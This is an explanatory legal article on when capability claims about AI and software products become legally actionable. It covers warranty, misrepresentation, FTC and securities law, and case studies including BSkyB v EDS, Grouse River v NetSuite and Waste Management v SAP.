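# When capability claims about AI systems become legally actionable

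## What makes a claim actionable

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, how well, or how safely. Developers and sellers make such claims in advertisements, sales pitches, benchmark tables, investor presentations and safety reports. A claim is actionable if it can support a lawsuit or a regulator's action, usually because it is false or misleading, but under some laws because the speaker had no good evidence for it. Most of these rules are decades old, and judges and regulators apply them to AI much as they applied them to earlier products such as television antennas.

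Suppose a company sells software that reads invoices and claims on its product page, "Our model is 98% accurate." In use, the software gets one invoice in ten wrong. A customer could sue over that claim, as could a competitor that lost business to the company or a shareholder who bought its stock when the product looked good. A regulator could act even if none of them sued. They would not all have to prove the same things.

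### Four legal routes

The table gives the position in simplified form, mainly for the United States.

| Route | Who can bring the case | Does the speaker's state of mind matter? | Is proof of reliance necessary? | Who carries the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and warranty | The buyer | No | Generally not, if the statement was part of the bargain | The buyer proves the breach; the seller must show that a statement fell outside the bargain |
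| Misrepresentation and deceit | A person who acted on the statement | Yes for deceit; English law also reaches careless statements | Yes | The claimant; in England the speaker may have to prove reasonable grounds |
| Advertising and consumer protection | Regulators, competitors and, in many states, consumers | Usually not | Not for the regulator; private suits vary | Whoever brings the case, though advertisers must hold evidence for factual claims |
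| Securities fraud | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Usually yes; not for errors in a registration statement | Yes for investors, who can often presume it; no for the SEC | The investor or the SEC |

The customer's simplest claim is breach of warranty. Under the sales statute in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), any "affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods creates an express warranty once it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to warrant anything. Under the official commentary printed with the D.C. Code, which has the same rule, buyers need not show any particular reliance on the statement, and a seller who wants to keep it out of the agreement must bring clear proof. A blanket disclaimer of "all warranties" does not cancel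 the description of what the seller sold.

Courts use this commentary as guidance but are not bound by it. The statute covers sales of goods, so it is arguable whether it applies to software that a customer only subscribes to. Business contracts also tend to include an entire agreement clause, which makes the signed document the whole agreement, so a figure from a web page may not become part of the contract.

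A buyer can sometimes sue for misrepresentation over a claim that the contract left out, because the wrong is the false statement that led the buyer to sign. For deceit, the common-law claim of fraud, our customer must prove that the seller knew the 98% figure was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the figure influenced the purchase. English law offers an easier claim. Under section 2 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that made a false statement before a contract must pay for the resulting loss "unless he proves that he had reasonable ground to believe" it. Once the customer showed that the figure was false and caused a loss, the seller would have to produce its tests to show that it had good reason to believe the figure.

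The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, can act against a claim without proving that it deceived anyone. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material. The FTC also need not prove actual injury, according to a legal outline from the American advertisers' trade association (ANA, 2025). Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement, but a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992, and the FTC still uses it.

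Under the statement, a seller is liable if a claim conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false. An advertised accuracy of 98%, for example, might mean that 98 invoices in 100 are free of errors, or that the software reads 98 characters in 100 correctly. In the second case, a 100-character invoice would contain two mistakes on average. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable readers often read only the headline.

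Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that many of the FTC's recent cases on AI washing (overstating how far a product uses AI or what its AI can do) involve claims made to other businesses, which are held to the same standards as claims made to consumers. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use. A developer that gives its resellers the 98% claim could therefore face a case over their advertisements.

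An investor can sue over a false claim about software without ever having used it. The complaint is that the claim propped up the stock price, and it is usually brought under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), the investor must prove six things: a material misrepresentation or omission, scienter (a guilty state of mind), a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misrepresentation and the loss. The legal textbook Open Casebook treats these as essentially the elements of common-law fraud. Congress added strict pleading rules for investors in 1995.

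Purchasers have less to prove if the same sentence appears in a registration statement, the document a company files before it offers stock to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue over a material misstatement there without proving intent to deceive, so an honest mistake about the 98% would be enough.

### The recurring terms

A representation is a statement of fact, express or implied, on which another person may act. "Our model is 98% accurate" is an express one. A chart comparing the model's score with a rival's implies that the company tested both in the same way. It is harder to sue over silence. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A company that advertises 98% accuracy without disclosing that the figure holds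 only for clean scans may well have told a half-truth, whereas publishing no accuracy figure would be a pure omission.

Puffery is praise too vague to be tested, such as "the smartest invoice assistant on the planet". Courts assume that no reasonable person relies on it, and *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), the law firm Venable's guide for companies that issue securities, classifies it as immaterial. Context can make such praise actionable. The FTC once rejected a puffery defense for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

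Courts do not always draw the line where an engineer would. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a March 2025 ruling on Cruise, the self-driving car unit of General Motors. The court threw out the investors' challenge to phrases such as "fully driverless" but let them proceed over "Level 4 autonomy", a grade on an engineering scale, although the two mean much the same thing. Pao, Waxman and Piroli, who practice at the law firm Cooley, attribute this to judges' difficulty with technical language, and they expect companies to retreat into vaguer words. A more charitable reading is that a grade with published criteria gives a court something to check. On either reading, "98% accurate" is closer to "Level 4" than to "fully driverless".

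An opinion expresses a belief without claiming certainty, as in "We believe our model is the most accurate on the market." The leading American authority is *Omnicare* (2015), a US Supreme Court case about a pharmacy company's stated belief that its contracts were lawful. The Court used the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. That statement is verifiable, and it is false if a competitor has already launched a sharper set, even if she didn't know about it. If she had said "I believe" first, and meant it, the statement would have been true.

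Saying "we believe" does not fully protect a claim. The speaker must actually hold the belief, and any fact included in the sentence must be true. For example, "we believe our model is the most accurate because an outside laboratory tested it" is not protected if no laboratory tested it. An opinion can also mislead by omission when it implies an inquiry that never took place. An investor who reads that a company believes in its 98% figure may fairly suppose that someone measured it. Still, the phrase works well in practice. In August 2025 a California federal court dismissed investors' claims over the AI features of GitLab, a maker of software development tools, partly because the company had kept to "we believe" and "we feel".

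A forward-looking statement is a claim about plans or future performance, such as "Our next model will reach 99% by the end of next year." The U.S. Code shields such statements from private securities suits if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. This safe harbor protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A private developer pitching to investors has to rely instead on a judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which, as Venable notes, also protects forecasts that come with adequate warnings. Neither protection covers claims about current performance, such as "Our model is 98% accurate."

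A claim is material if it would matter to a reasonable buyer's or investor's decision. If a company advertises a 98% score for its invoice model, an actual score of 90% would matter to most accounts departments, but 97.9% probably would not. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers do not care about. For investors, information is material if it would have "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of what they knew, a Supreme Court standard quoted in the National Law Review.

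Reliance means acting because of the statement, as when a customer chooses the invoice software because of the 98% claim. Few shareholders could prove this, since most have never seen the product page. The Supreme Court therefore allows courts to presume that an investor relied on the claim through the stock price if the claim was public and material, the stock traded in an efficient market, and the investor traded before the truth came out. The defendant can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the claim never affected the price.

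Fraud requires scienter, which means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true. An executive who approves the 98% claim after seeing an internal test result of 90% has scienter, unlike one whose engineers reported 98% in good faith.

### Evaluation reports as claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An evaluation report is a developer's published account of how its system performed on tests, and it can be as short as a table of benchmark scores in a launch announcement. A system card is a longer document released with a new model that covers how the developer trained it, what it can do and what the safety tests found. Outsiders treat these documents as disclosures. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the maker of the Claude models on openness, uses a passage from the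 Claude 4 system card as the basis for its entry on training data.

Buyers can run their own trials, but published scores are a quicker way to draw up a shortlist. According to the D.C. Code's commentary on warranties, technical specifications can describe goods more exactly than words do, so a benchmark table attached to a sales proposal could become part of the bargain.

Investors also read benchmark scores, with some skepticism. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) compared the company's results on a coding benchmark with those of its rivals, but argued that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months and that the company's real advantage was its hold on business customers. Buyers may also be giving benchmarks less weight. Futurum Group, which published *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, surveyed 820 decision makers in the first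 half of 2026 and found that productivity gains (55%) and cost reduction (51%) were the leading measures of success for AI. A defendant could use findings like these to argue that a difference of a point or two on a benchmark is not material. The argument would be weaker against the FTC, which presumes that express performance claims are material.

### How much each outcome proves

A complaint presents one side's factual allegations, which may turn out to be wrong.

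Defendants usually respond first with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. A dismissal may therefore mean that the words were puffery, or only that the plaintiffs gave too little detail. In the GitLab case, as Pao and colleagues recount, three former employees complained of performance gaps but could not identify a single feature that fell short. A refusal to dismiss doesn't prove that a claim was false either. The Cruise ruling left open whether the cars met the Level 4 criteria. Even the influential *Omnicare* decision came at this early stage. The Supreme Court set out how to judge opinions and sent the case back without deciding whether the company had misled anyone.

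Summary judgment comes after the pleading stage, once the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. The judge decides without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Because the ruling is based on evidence, it carries more weight than rulings at the pleading stage. A denial means only that a trial is necessary.

Most cases that survive that long settle. A settlement shows what the parties would accept to end the dispute, but seldom who was right. According to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Omnicare Ruling Addresses Company Opinion Statements* (2015), Omnicare agreed in 2009 to pay $98 million to resolve government accusations about kickbacks, in a settlement that included no finding of wrongdoing.

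A consent order is a binding settlement with a regulator. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the order binds only the company that signed it. Lawyers study these orders because they show which claims the regulator objects to and what evidence it wants to see. An SEC order to stop violating the anti-fraud rules also removes a company's safe harbor for forward-looking statements for three years, unless the SEC provides otherwise. Recommendations from the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, have no legal effect but can be as influential as consent orders. Fleischaker points out that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite the recommendations.

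A judgment after a trial carries the most weight on the facts. Witnesses testify under oath, the other side cross-examines them, and a judge or jury decides what the speaker said, whether it was false and what the speaker knew. Appeal courts rarely overturn those findings. Few disputes over what software could do reach such a judgment.

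## BSkyB v EDS: a software bid judged to be fraud

In *BSkyB v EDS*, decided in January 2010, the High Court in London found that EDS, an American computer services company, had used deceit to win a contract for a customer management system. The system cost more than five times its budget. EDS lied about the delivery date, not about what the software could do. But the court had to decide what an expert tells a customer by giving an estimate, and the same question comes up whenever a seller quotes a figure that the buyer cannot check.

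### The project

In early 2000 Sky, the British satellite broadcaster, was losing too many subscribers. That February it told investors it would replace four old computer systems with a single new one within 12 months, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall (2010). The new system was for customer relationship management (CRM), the software call centre staff use to deal with subscribers. EDS and the consultancy PwC bid for the work. Joe Galloway, who ran EDS's CRM business and led its bid, told Sky the system could go live in nine months and be complete in 18, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

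Sky chose EDS and signed a letter of intent on 9 August 2000 so that work could begin, with a contact centre due to go live the following April. That date had slipped by the time the two sides signed a contract on 30 November. The contract set go-live for 31 July 2001 and completion for 1 March 2002.

Accounts of the case give different prices for the contract. *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), written by two barristers for the Society for Computers and Law, refers to a £54 million contract, the figure in EDS's tender, but gives the contract's budget as £47.6 million. The lower figure, usually rounded to £48 million, is fairer to compare with the final bill.

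The first phase was unfinished in July 2001, when a further agreement raised the budget and extended the deadlines. In March 2002 Sky took over the project from EDS. Sky said the system was not complete until March 2006, four years late, and cost about £265 million. It had sued in August 2004, and by the start of the trial it was claiming £709 million, including profits it said it had lost because of the delay. EDS denied fraud and, as Post's *Love my tender* reports, said that the scope of Sky's requirements had kept changing.

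The trial took 109 days between October 2007 and July 2008, and the judgment of 26 January 2010 runs to 468 pages. Hewlett-Packard (HP), which had bought EDS in 2008, called the case a legacy issue and said it would seek permission to appeal. SCL reproduced the court's order for a payment of £200 million on account. Some reports put that payment at £270 million, the sum EDS later accepted as the minimum damages. On 8 June 2010 the companies announced a settlement of £318 million covering damages, costs and expenses, so no higher court reviewed the judgment.

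### Where most of the fraud claim failed

Sky accused EDS of five fraudulent misrepresentations, about its resources, the time the project would take, the cost of the project, the technology and the working methods, but four of the five allegations failed.

Before the contract, EDS wrote in a letter that it had "the resources" for the job. Sky argued that a company could not honestly write this without working out how many people it would need, with what skills and when. The judge thought Sky was reading too much into the letter. In context, it meant that the EDS group had suitable people it could assign as needed. He was impressed by expert evidence on the "cone of uncertainty", the idea that estimates of effort range very widely when a software project begins and narrow as the work proceeds. He concluded from this that no supplier could reserve staff at the outset for the whole of a large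 project.

Sky had evidence that EDS doubted it could staff the project. An article on Mondaq describes an email in which EDS management warned of a serious staff shortage if the bid succeeded, because this was the height of the dot-com boom. The court still found that EDS had reasonable grounds for believing it could find the people, so an internal warning does not by itself make a company's statement baseless.

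The allegations about "proven technology" and working methods also failed, but they were side issues. In his later ruling on legal costs, the trial judge treated them as the clearest of Sky's defeats (Ramsey, 2010). By Sky's own count, they took up only about 3.5% of the trial transcript. Sky had spent roughly £49 million on the case, and the judge awarded it 85% of its costs. He withheld the rest because Sky had made such wide-ranging allegations and won on one central point.

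### What an estimate implies

That point concerned EDS's dates, which were forecasts, and a forecast is not a lie merely because it turns out wrong. The claim succeeded because the judge accepted that EDS had told Sky something else along with the dates.

1. A supplier with expert knowledge gives a customer a date. The customer cannot check it, and knows that the supplier can.
2. The customer therefore takes the date to rest on some work. By giving it, the supplier represents that it has properly analysed how long the job will take, and that it believes, on reasonable grounds, that it can meet the date.
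3. Those are statements about the present. They are true or false on the day the supplier makes them, whatever happens to the project afterwards.
4. If nobody did the analysis, they are false. Whether the falsehood amounts to deceit, negligence or an innocent mistake depends on what the speaker knew.

The US Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision treats opinions in a similar way.

The judge also accepted that a proper analysis has four stages: work out what has to be done, calculate the resources needed, work out how many people that means within the period, and check that those people are available. For the dates, EDS had not tried to establish what work go-live required or how many people a nine-month schedule would take, and it had done no credible planning of the order of the tasks. SCL reports that EDS accepted that the representation was false, so the only remaining question was whether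 Galloway had been dishonest, careless or innocently wrong.

Sky made the same kind of claim about cost, but it failed because EDS had followed a recognisable estimating process to reach the £54 million in its tender, and Sky could not show that the process was improper. The final bill was several times larger, but that did not make the estimate dishonest. The £47.6 million budget in the contract did not help Sky either. The In-House Lawyer (2010), a magazine for company lawyers, explains that the way the contract set out the budget strongly suggested that EDS was not saying it could or would deliver for that sum, so in the judge's view the budget carried no implied statement about delivery.

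The claims about time and cost had different outcomes, which Out-Law found odd given the obvious link between them. Cost depends mainly on the total amount of work, but the finishing date also depends on how many people can usefully work at once and which tasks have to wait for others. A builder who knows that a house will take 100 weeks of labour can price it, but cannot promise that ten people will finish it in ten weeks, because the roof cannot go on until the walls are up. EDS had added up the labour but had not checked whether the tasks could be scheduled to meet the date it promised.

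The law can tolerate large errors in an estimate. To calculate damages, the judge had to estimate what would have happened if Sky had hired PwC, and he concluded that PwC's project would have needed about twice the effort PwC first estimated. PwC's bid was therefore badly wrong too. The important difference between the two bids was the work behind the estimates, not their accuracy.

### The emails and the bid leader

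Few fraud claims over software bids get as far as this one, because plaintiffs seldom have evidence of what the seller was thinking, but Sky had plenty. Deeth Williams Wall describes many internal emails in which project team members doubted that EDS could deliver in the time and for the price quoted, and says that the delivery staff repeatedly urged the sales staff to be more realistic. EDS's contract review team had concluded that the project could not meet the timescale given to Sky.

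The worst episode was a planning session on 12 October 2000, before the contract. The judge found that Galloway started from the date he wanted and made the programme fit it, despite the strong disagreement and evident distress of his staff. Galloway knew, the judge said, that the result was "a marketing/sales ploy for the client". The judge found that his conduct "went beyond carelessness or gross carelessness and was dishonest", and that he aimed to win the project and use it to advance himself within EDS. According to Out-Law, much of the calculation behind EDS's bid was said to have been done on whiteboards, which left the company little to show the court.

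Galloway also lied at length under oath about his MBA and forged emails to cover up the lie. He claimed to have earned the degree at a college in the US Virgin Islands, but the college was a website selling degrees. Sky's side applied there on behalf of Lulu, a dog belonging to its barrister, and Lulu received the same degree with better marks. The judge decided that he could not rely on anything Galloway said without supporting evidence.

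Deeth Williams Wall argues that without Galloway's perjury about his degree there would probably have been no finding of fraud, and that this was otherwise a fairly typical case of a vendor overselling. Out-Law also thinks the result might have been different if Galloway had been merely reckless and otherwise believable. They are partly right, because the perjury took away his best chance of persuading the court that he had honestly believed in the dates. But the judge warned against treating dishonesty on one subject as proof of deceit on another, and the court would still have had the emails and the colleagues' testimony if Galloway had told the truth about his degree.

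Deeth Williams Wall points out that neither bid could have produced a working system within a year, and suggests that Sky's executives, having already announced the project, welcomed what they were told. The judge nonetheless found that Sky had relied on EDS's timescales and would otherwise have hired PwC.

### Why the £30 million cap gave way

The contract limited each side's liability to £30 million and excluded claims for lost profits, revenue and anticipated savings. Such terms are standard in software contracts, and they were effective against most of Sky's claims. The judge valued two parts of the loss from EDS's breaches of contract at £16.3 million and £48.8 million, about £65 million together, but the cap would have limited Sky's recovery to £30 million.

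English courts have long refused to let a party contract out of its own fraud, and EDS accepted that neither the cap nor the exclusions would protect it if Sky proved deceit. A victim of deceit can also recover unforeseeable losses, as another Mondaq article explains, whereas ordinary contract damages cover only foreseeable ones. One false statement about time therefore raised EDS's exposure from £30 million to at least £270 million.

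EDS made a very similar false statement during the renegotiation in July 2001, with far smaller consequences. It told Sky that it now had an achievable plan based on proper analysis and re-planning, but it had not done that work. Galloway had left the company by then, and the judge found the statement negligent rather than dishonest. According to an earlier SCL summary of the judgment, EDS was liable under section 2 of the Misrepresentation Act, which requires a speaker to prove reasonable grounds for the statement, but the £30 million cap applied to that liability.

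EDS had tried to avoid that liability by relying on the entire agreement clause, under which the contract superseded any earlier representations. The judge read the clause narrowly. It stopped Sky from arguing that something EDS said during the bid had become a separate promise alongside the contract, known as a collateral warranty. But a misrepresentation claim is a complaint that a false statement led the customer to sign, not that a promise was broken, and nothing in the clause gave up Sky's right to make that complaint. Building Law Monthly's *The Scope of an Entire Agreement Clause* stresses that the decision concerned the wording of one clause, so a supplier that drafts more carefully might succeed, although the Misrepresentation Act would still require the term to be reasonable. American courts are often readier to let such clauses defeat claims based on the sales pitch.

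### One dishonest mind

Only one person at EDS, Galloway, committed the fraud. Sky's allegations of dishonesty against three other EDS managers failed, and the costs ruling states explicitly that this was not a systematic fraud by the company. Galloway both knew that the dates had no basis and gave them to Sky himself. Two rulings from the Commercial Court in London in 2026 show how hard a claim becomes when the facts are less favourable to the claimant.

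In *Jinxin Inc v Marco Auletta & Ors* (Knowles, 2026), the court dismissed claims worth $715 million over the purchase of a majority stake in MPS, a sports media rights agency that collapsed two years after the sale. The Law Gazette counts 16 alleged representations, nine of them implied. The court declined to imply broad assurances from due diligence papers, business plans and answers to the buyer's questions. Lascelles, in *Implied representations in share sale disputes*, concludes that implied representations depend heavily on context, and notes that the claims failed despite some unattractive documents from the time. He contrasts the ruling with *Ivanishvili v Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda)*, in which the Privy Council held that the victim of a deceit need not always have been consciously aware of the representation. The Privy Council's holding would help a customer who assumed that EDS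 had done its planning without putting the thought into words.

The second ruling is about who has to be dishonest. *Veranova Bidco LP v Johnson Matthey PLC & Ors* (Dias, 2026) concerned the sale of a business that made drug ingredients. The seller, Johnson Matthey, had warranted that the business was not renegotiating any key contract on terms that would harm it. But the business's largest customer for one ingredient, which was paying about $16 a gram, had received a rival offer of about $8 and was entitled to buy elsewhere unless the business matched it. The judge found that the warranty was false and that the seller had not properly disclosed the offer. However, the sale contract allowed the buyer to recover only for fraud or wilful misconduct.

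The buyer's main argument was that the company had committed fraud because it gave the warranty while at least one of its senior executives knew the facts that made it false. The judge rejected this because English law has no "composite fraud", in which a court combines one innocent person's knowledge with another innocent person's statement to find the company dishonest. The buyer had to identify one individual whose mind counted as the company's and who met three conditions. That person had to know the true facts, know enough about the warranty to see that those facts mattered to it (or not care what warranties the company was giving), and know that the facts made the warranty false (or be reckless about it).

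None of the executives met the test for fraud. The finance director signed the contract, but the judge accepted that he had never heard of the rival offer. The chief executive knew about the offer, but the buyer could not prove that anyone had taken him through the relevant warranty. He admitted that perhaps he should have asked whether his staff had disclosed the offer. The judge said this might have been negligent but was not fraud. Recklessness in this branch of law means indifference to the truth, not lack of care. An executive is not indifferent if he trusts a proper disclosure process, which in this case was run by outside lawyers.

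The buyer had dropped a separate deceit claim before trial, but the parties agreed that the test for fraud under the contract was substantially the same.

### The testers and the marketers

Suppose the brochure for the company's invoice software claims 98% accuracy, a figure from an early trial on clean scans. Last month the company's testers measured 90% for the current version on ordinary customer invoices. A customer reads the brochure, signs a contract with a liability cap and loses money.

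If the marketing manager honestly believed the 98% figure, and nobody who knew about the 90% had any part in the brochure, the customer has no claim in deceit. This is true even if the company's staff collectively knew enough to see that the figure was false. The customer could still sue under section 2 of the Misrepresentation Act, and the company would struggle to prove it had reasonable grounds for believing a figure that its own test results contradicted. But those damages would be subject to the liability cap, as Sky's were for the 2001 statement.

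If a tester had emailed the manager the new result and the brochure still went out unchanged, the manager is in much the same position as Galloway, and the liability cap probably won't apply.

The case is harder if a head of testing sees the brochure, knows that the figure is wrong and says nothing. English judges accept that someone who knows the truth, and knows that a colleague is making the false statement, can adopt it by letting it stand. The customer would have to show that the head of testing had enough responsibility for the claim that the court should treat her state of mind as the company's. The knowledge of a junior tester who happened to see the brochure probably would not be enough.

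Or the manager may have made up the 98% without asking anybody. On the reasoning in *BSkyB*, a precise accuracy figure from the maker of the software surely implies that someone measured it, so the manager has told a lie even if a later test happens to come out at 98%. (The customer would then have little loss to claim for.)

This rule seems to favour companies whose sales staff never hear from the engineers, but it has limits. A manager who suspects that a figure is wrong and decides not to ask, for fear of the answer, has what English law calls blind-eye knowledge, which counts as dishonesty. And when many people in a company know the truth, a court may infer that the person who spoke for it did not really believe the statement. A genuine sign-off procedure, in which testers check every published figure, protects a company better than keeping its sales staff uninformed, because under *Veranova*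 a manager who relies on one is careless at worst.

A customer with bargaining power can deal with the problem in the contract. Dias discusses another 2026 case, *Synthos v Ineos*, where the sale contract treated the knowledge of certain named individuals as the company's own. The judge thought, though he did not have to decide, that this allowed him to pool what each of them knew when assessing a warranty about the seller's awareness. A buyer of AI software could similarly ask for a warranty that the vendor knows of no test result below the advertised figure, and a clause that counts what the head of testing knows as the vendor's knowledge.

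## NetSuite, SAP and a trading computer: disputes that contracts and settlements decided

*BSkyB v EDS* is unusual because a judge heard the evidence about a failed software project and published his reasons. Most such disputes end earlier or with less explanation. Because contracts cap the seller's liability, a buyer with large losses usually has to prove fraud to recover more than the cap, and a fraud case can fail without any finding on how good the software was. Trials also embarrass both sides by exposing the seller's internal emails and the buyer's handling of the project. The energy company National Grid settled its suit against the IT firm Wipro over a failed business system, and IEEE Spectrum's *Lawsuits Show It Takes Two Parties to Spark IT Project Dumpster Fire* argues that a trial would have made National Grid's own managers look bad.

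### Sorting a sales pitch

Grouse River Outfitters, a Canadian retailer of firearms and outdoor gear, began looking in 2012 for one system to replace its separate programs for stock, sales and accounts. It chose NetSuite, an online business software company that Oracle later bought, and the two signed contracts in March 2014. Grouse River said that the system missed its September 2014 deadline and that the checkout software still had errors in April 2016. It sued in a California federal court that year.

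In *Grouse River Outfitters Ltd v. NetSuite, Inc*, Judge Laurel Beeler (2016) dismissed the retailer's fraud claims as too vague, although its complaint ran to 41 pages and 244 paragraphs. A plaintiff in federal court must give the "who, what, when, where, and how" of each alleged fraud. Grouse River had listed many sales statements and alleged that "most if not all" of them were false, without specifying which. Much of the rest of the complaint described what the software failed to do, which may be a breach of contract, but fraud requires a particular false statement. Beeler let Grouse River rewrite its complaint, and the new version survived.

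NetSuite then argued that most of the statements were puffery or promises. Beeler (2018), in a later order in the same case, sorted them.

| What NetSuite allegedly told Grouse River | How the court classified it |
|---|---|
| The software would let companies of all sizes offer the kind of shopping experience Apple does | Puffery |
| It was the "No. 1 cloud business management suite" | Puffery |
| Staff could see a customer's purchase history, online and in store | Fact about a present function |
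| Shoppers could create and manage lists of favorite items | Fact about a present function |
| The system could meet Grouse River's requirements | Fact, because the retailer had supplied a specific list |
| NetSuite would finish in four months, with a top-tier team and a status call every two weeks | Promise about the future |

The court mainly looked at how specific each statement was, though the results were not always consistent. NetSuite had also said that the online store would make products "fast & easy" to find and let customers shop through social media and mobile devices. The second claim could easily be checked, but Beeler treated the whole statement as puffery.

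The ruling on the retailer's requirements is the most useful one for buyers. "It will meet your needs" is normally too vague to sue over, but here it became a factual claim because Grouse River had asked about a written list of its requirements and NetSuite had answered yes. A buyer of invoice software could do the same by sending the vendor its 12 invoice formats and asking whether the software reads them all.

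Under California law a broken promise is fraud only if the speaker never intended to keep it, and Grouse River had not alleged that NetSuite never intended to finish in four months. In *BSkyB* the English judge found that EDS's dates implied a statement about the present, that EDS had done the analysis behind them. Grouse River had a basis for a similar argument, because its complaint alleged that NetSuite had quoted an *average* implementation time of 120 days. That sounds like a claim about past projects, which NetSuite's records could prove or disprove.

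### The clauses in the contract

The contract contained two provisions against claims based on the sales pitch. The first was an ordinary entire agreement clause, also called an integration clause in the US, under which the document "shall constitute the entire understanding between Customer and NetSuite". The clause works with the parol evidence rule, which stops a party from using earlier promises to contradict a final written contract.

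The second was a non-reliance clause: "The parties expressly disclaim reliance on any and all prior discussions". This is a more direct defense to a fraud claim, because the buyer has to prove reliance. If the company that bought the invoice software signs such a clause, it has stated in writing that the advertised 98% did not influence its purchase, even if that figure was its only reason for buying.

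Beeler held that the entire agreement clause did not block the fraud claims. She followed *Riverisland* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court restored a broad fraud exception to the parol evidence rule. Evidence of fraud is allowed because it bears on whether the contract is valid, and a clause in the contract cannot settle that question. Breaking a side promise is still not fraud by itself. NetSuite objected that the retailer's claims contradicted the contract, but Beeler found this circular because, in her view, they mainly contradicted the clauses denying that any outside promises had been made.

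She was less sure about the non-reliance clause, which neither side had properly argued. One California appeal court had refused to treat such a disclaimer as an automatic bar to a fraud claim, while another had held that a plaintiff who signed one could not justifiably rely on the sales pitch. She left the question open, and it went to the jury as part of the dispute over reliance. Courts in New York and Delaware are generally more willing to hold a business to a disclaimer it signed, especially a specific one. A vendor there might write, "Customer has not relied on any accuracy figure that does not appear in this agreement."

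NetSuite also relied on the economic loss rule. Under this rule, a buyer who only lost money because a product fell short must sue for breach of contract. The buyer can sue in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs such as negligence and fraud, only if the product also injured someone or damaged other property. If the invoice software misreads a total and its owner overpays a supplier, the loss is purely economic. The rule keeps buyers from escaping the limits they agreed to by treating a breach of contract as a tort.

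California makes an exception to the economic loss rule if the seller used misrepresentations to get the buyer to sign, because that wrong comes before the contract and is not a breach of it. Beeler applied the exception even to negligent misrepresentation. Sellers still raise the rule together with contractual defenses. In a 2023 case, *River Supply, Incorporated v. Oracle America, Inc. et al*, Oracle cited the economic loss rule, the integration clause and the liability cap in asking the court to dismiss a customer's claims.

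The cap, which had the greatest effect on Grouse River, limited either side's liability to "the equivalent of 12 months in subscription fees", and another term excluded lost profits. In a November 2018 order, Beeler enforced these limits against every claim except fraud. California lets businesses agree to such limits unless they are unconscionable, and Grouse River had not argued that these were. Grouse River blamed Oracle for the failure of its whole business, but it could recover at most a year's fees for breach of contract and had to prove fraud to recover more.

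### Five days before a jury

By the trial in July 2019, fraud in the inducement was the only claim left. Grouse River's lawyers had internal emails that look as damaging as those in *BSkyB*. In one, an employee discussing the customer loyalty feature wrote that "we sold this as though it already works" and that Grouse River would be used to test it. Another employee complained that sales staff had sold the checkout system as having serial-number controls for firearms, which it lacked. The project manager wrote that the customer thought it was buying a best-in-class product but that the product was "FAR from it". An Oracle witness admitted that the company had no version of its combined online and in-store retail product that worked in Canada.

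The jury found for Oracle, which had blamed the retailer's collapse on its managers and argued that the missing functions were outside the agreed price and scope. These details come from a Mondaq article by Tactical Law, a firm that represents Oracle's customers, so the choice of emails probably favors Grouse River. The verdict doesn't establish that the software worked. Juries in such cases don't normally publish reasons, and the jurors may have thought that nobody at NetSuite meant to deceive, that the retailer had not justifiably relied on the pitch, or that its losses had other causes.

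### An allegedly staged demonstration

The American trash company Waste Management sued the German software maker SAP in a Texas court in March 2008. It said it had spent more than $100 million on a business system that was "a complete and utter failure", and it also claimed over $350 million in benefits that working software would have brought. SAP had allegedly sold it waste and recycling software as a "tested, proven, out-of-the-box solution". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *SAP sued by trash hauler Waste Management* (2008) reports the complaint's allegation that nobody had tested a US version at any US company, and that only a few small European firms had licensed the software before 2005.

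The most serious allegation concerned a product demonstration in Walldorf, Germany, in June 2005. SAP executives and engineers showed what they said was the actual software. The complaint, as quoted by ITBusiness.ca, calls it a "mock-up version of that software intended to deceive Waste Management" and alleges that SAP admitted this in internal documents. Waste Management signed that October. According to Computerworld, it also alleged that SAP's salespeople were motivated by bonuses. It said that SAP's technical team had recommended a later version, but that SAP could not have booked the revenue from it immediately and the salespeople would have lost their bonuses. One of them stood to receive more than $1 million.

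SAP replied that Waste Management had not defined its requirements properly or on time and had not assigned enough knowledgeable people to the project. No court decided whether the demonstration was staged.

Waste Management would have had a strong claim if it had proved the allegation. A seller who shows a buyer software as the product on sale represents that the product can do what appears on the screen. That is a statement about the present, unlike SAP's alleged forecast of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in extra efficiency and revenue. But what a demonstration showed is hard to prove afterwards. The demonstration software went missing before trial, and Computerworld reported that each side said the other should have it. The case settled in 2010 for a one-time cash payment of an undisclosed amount.

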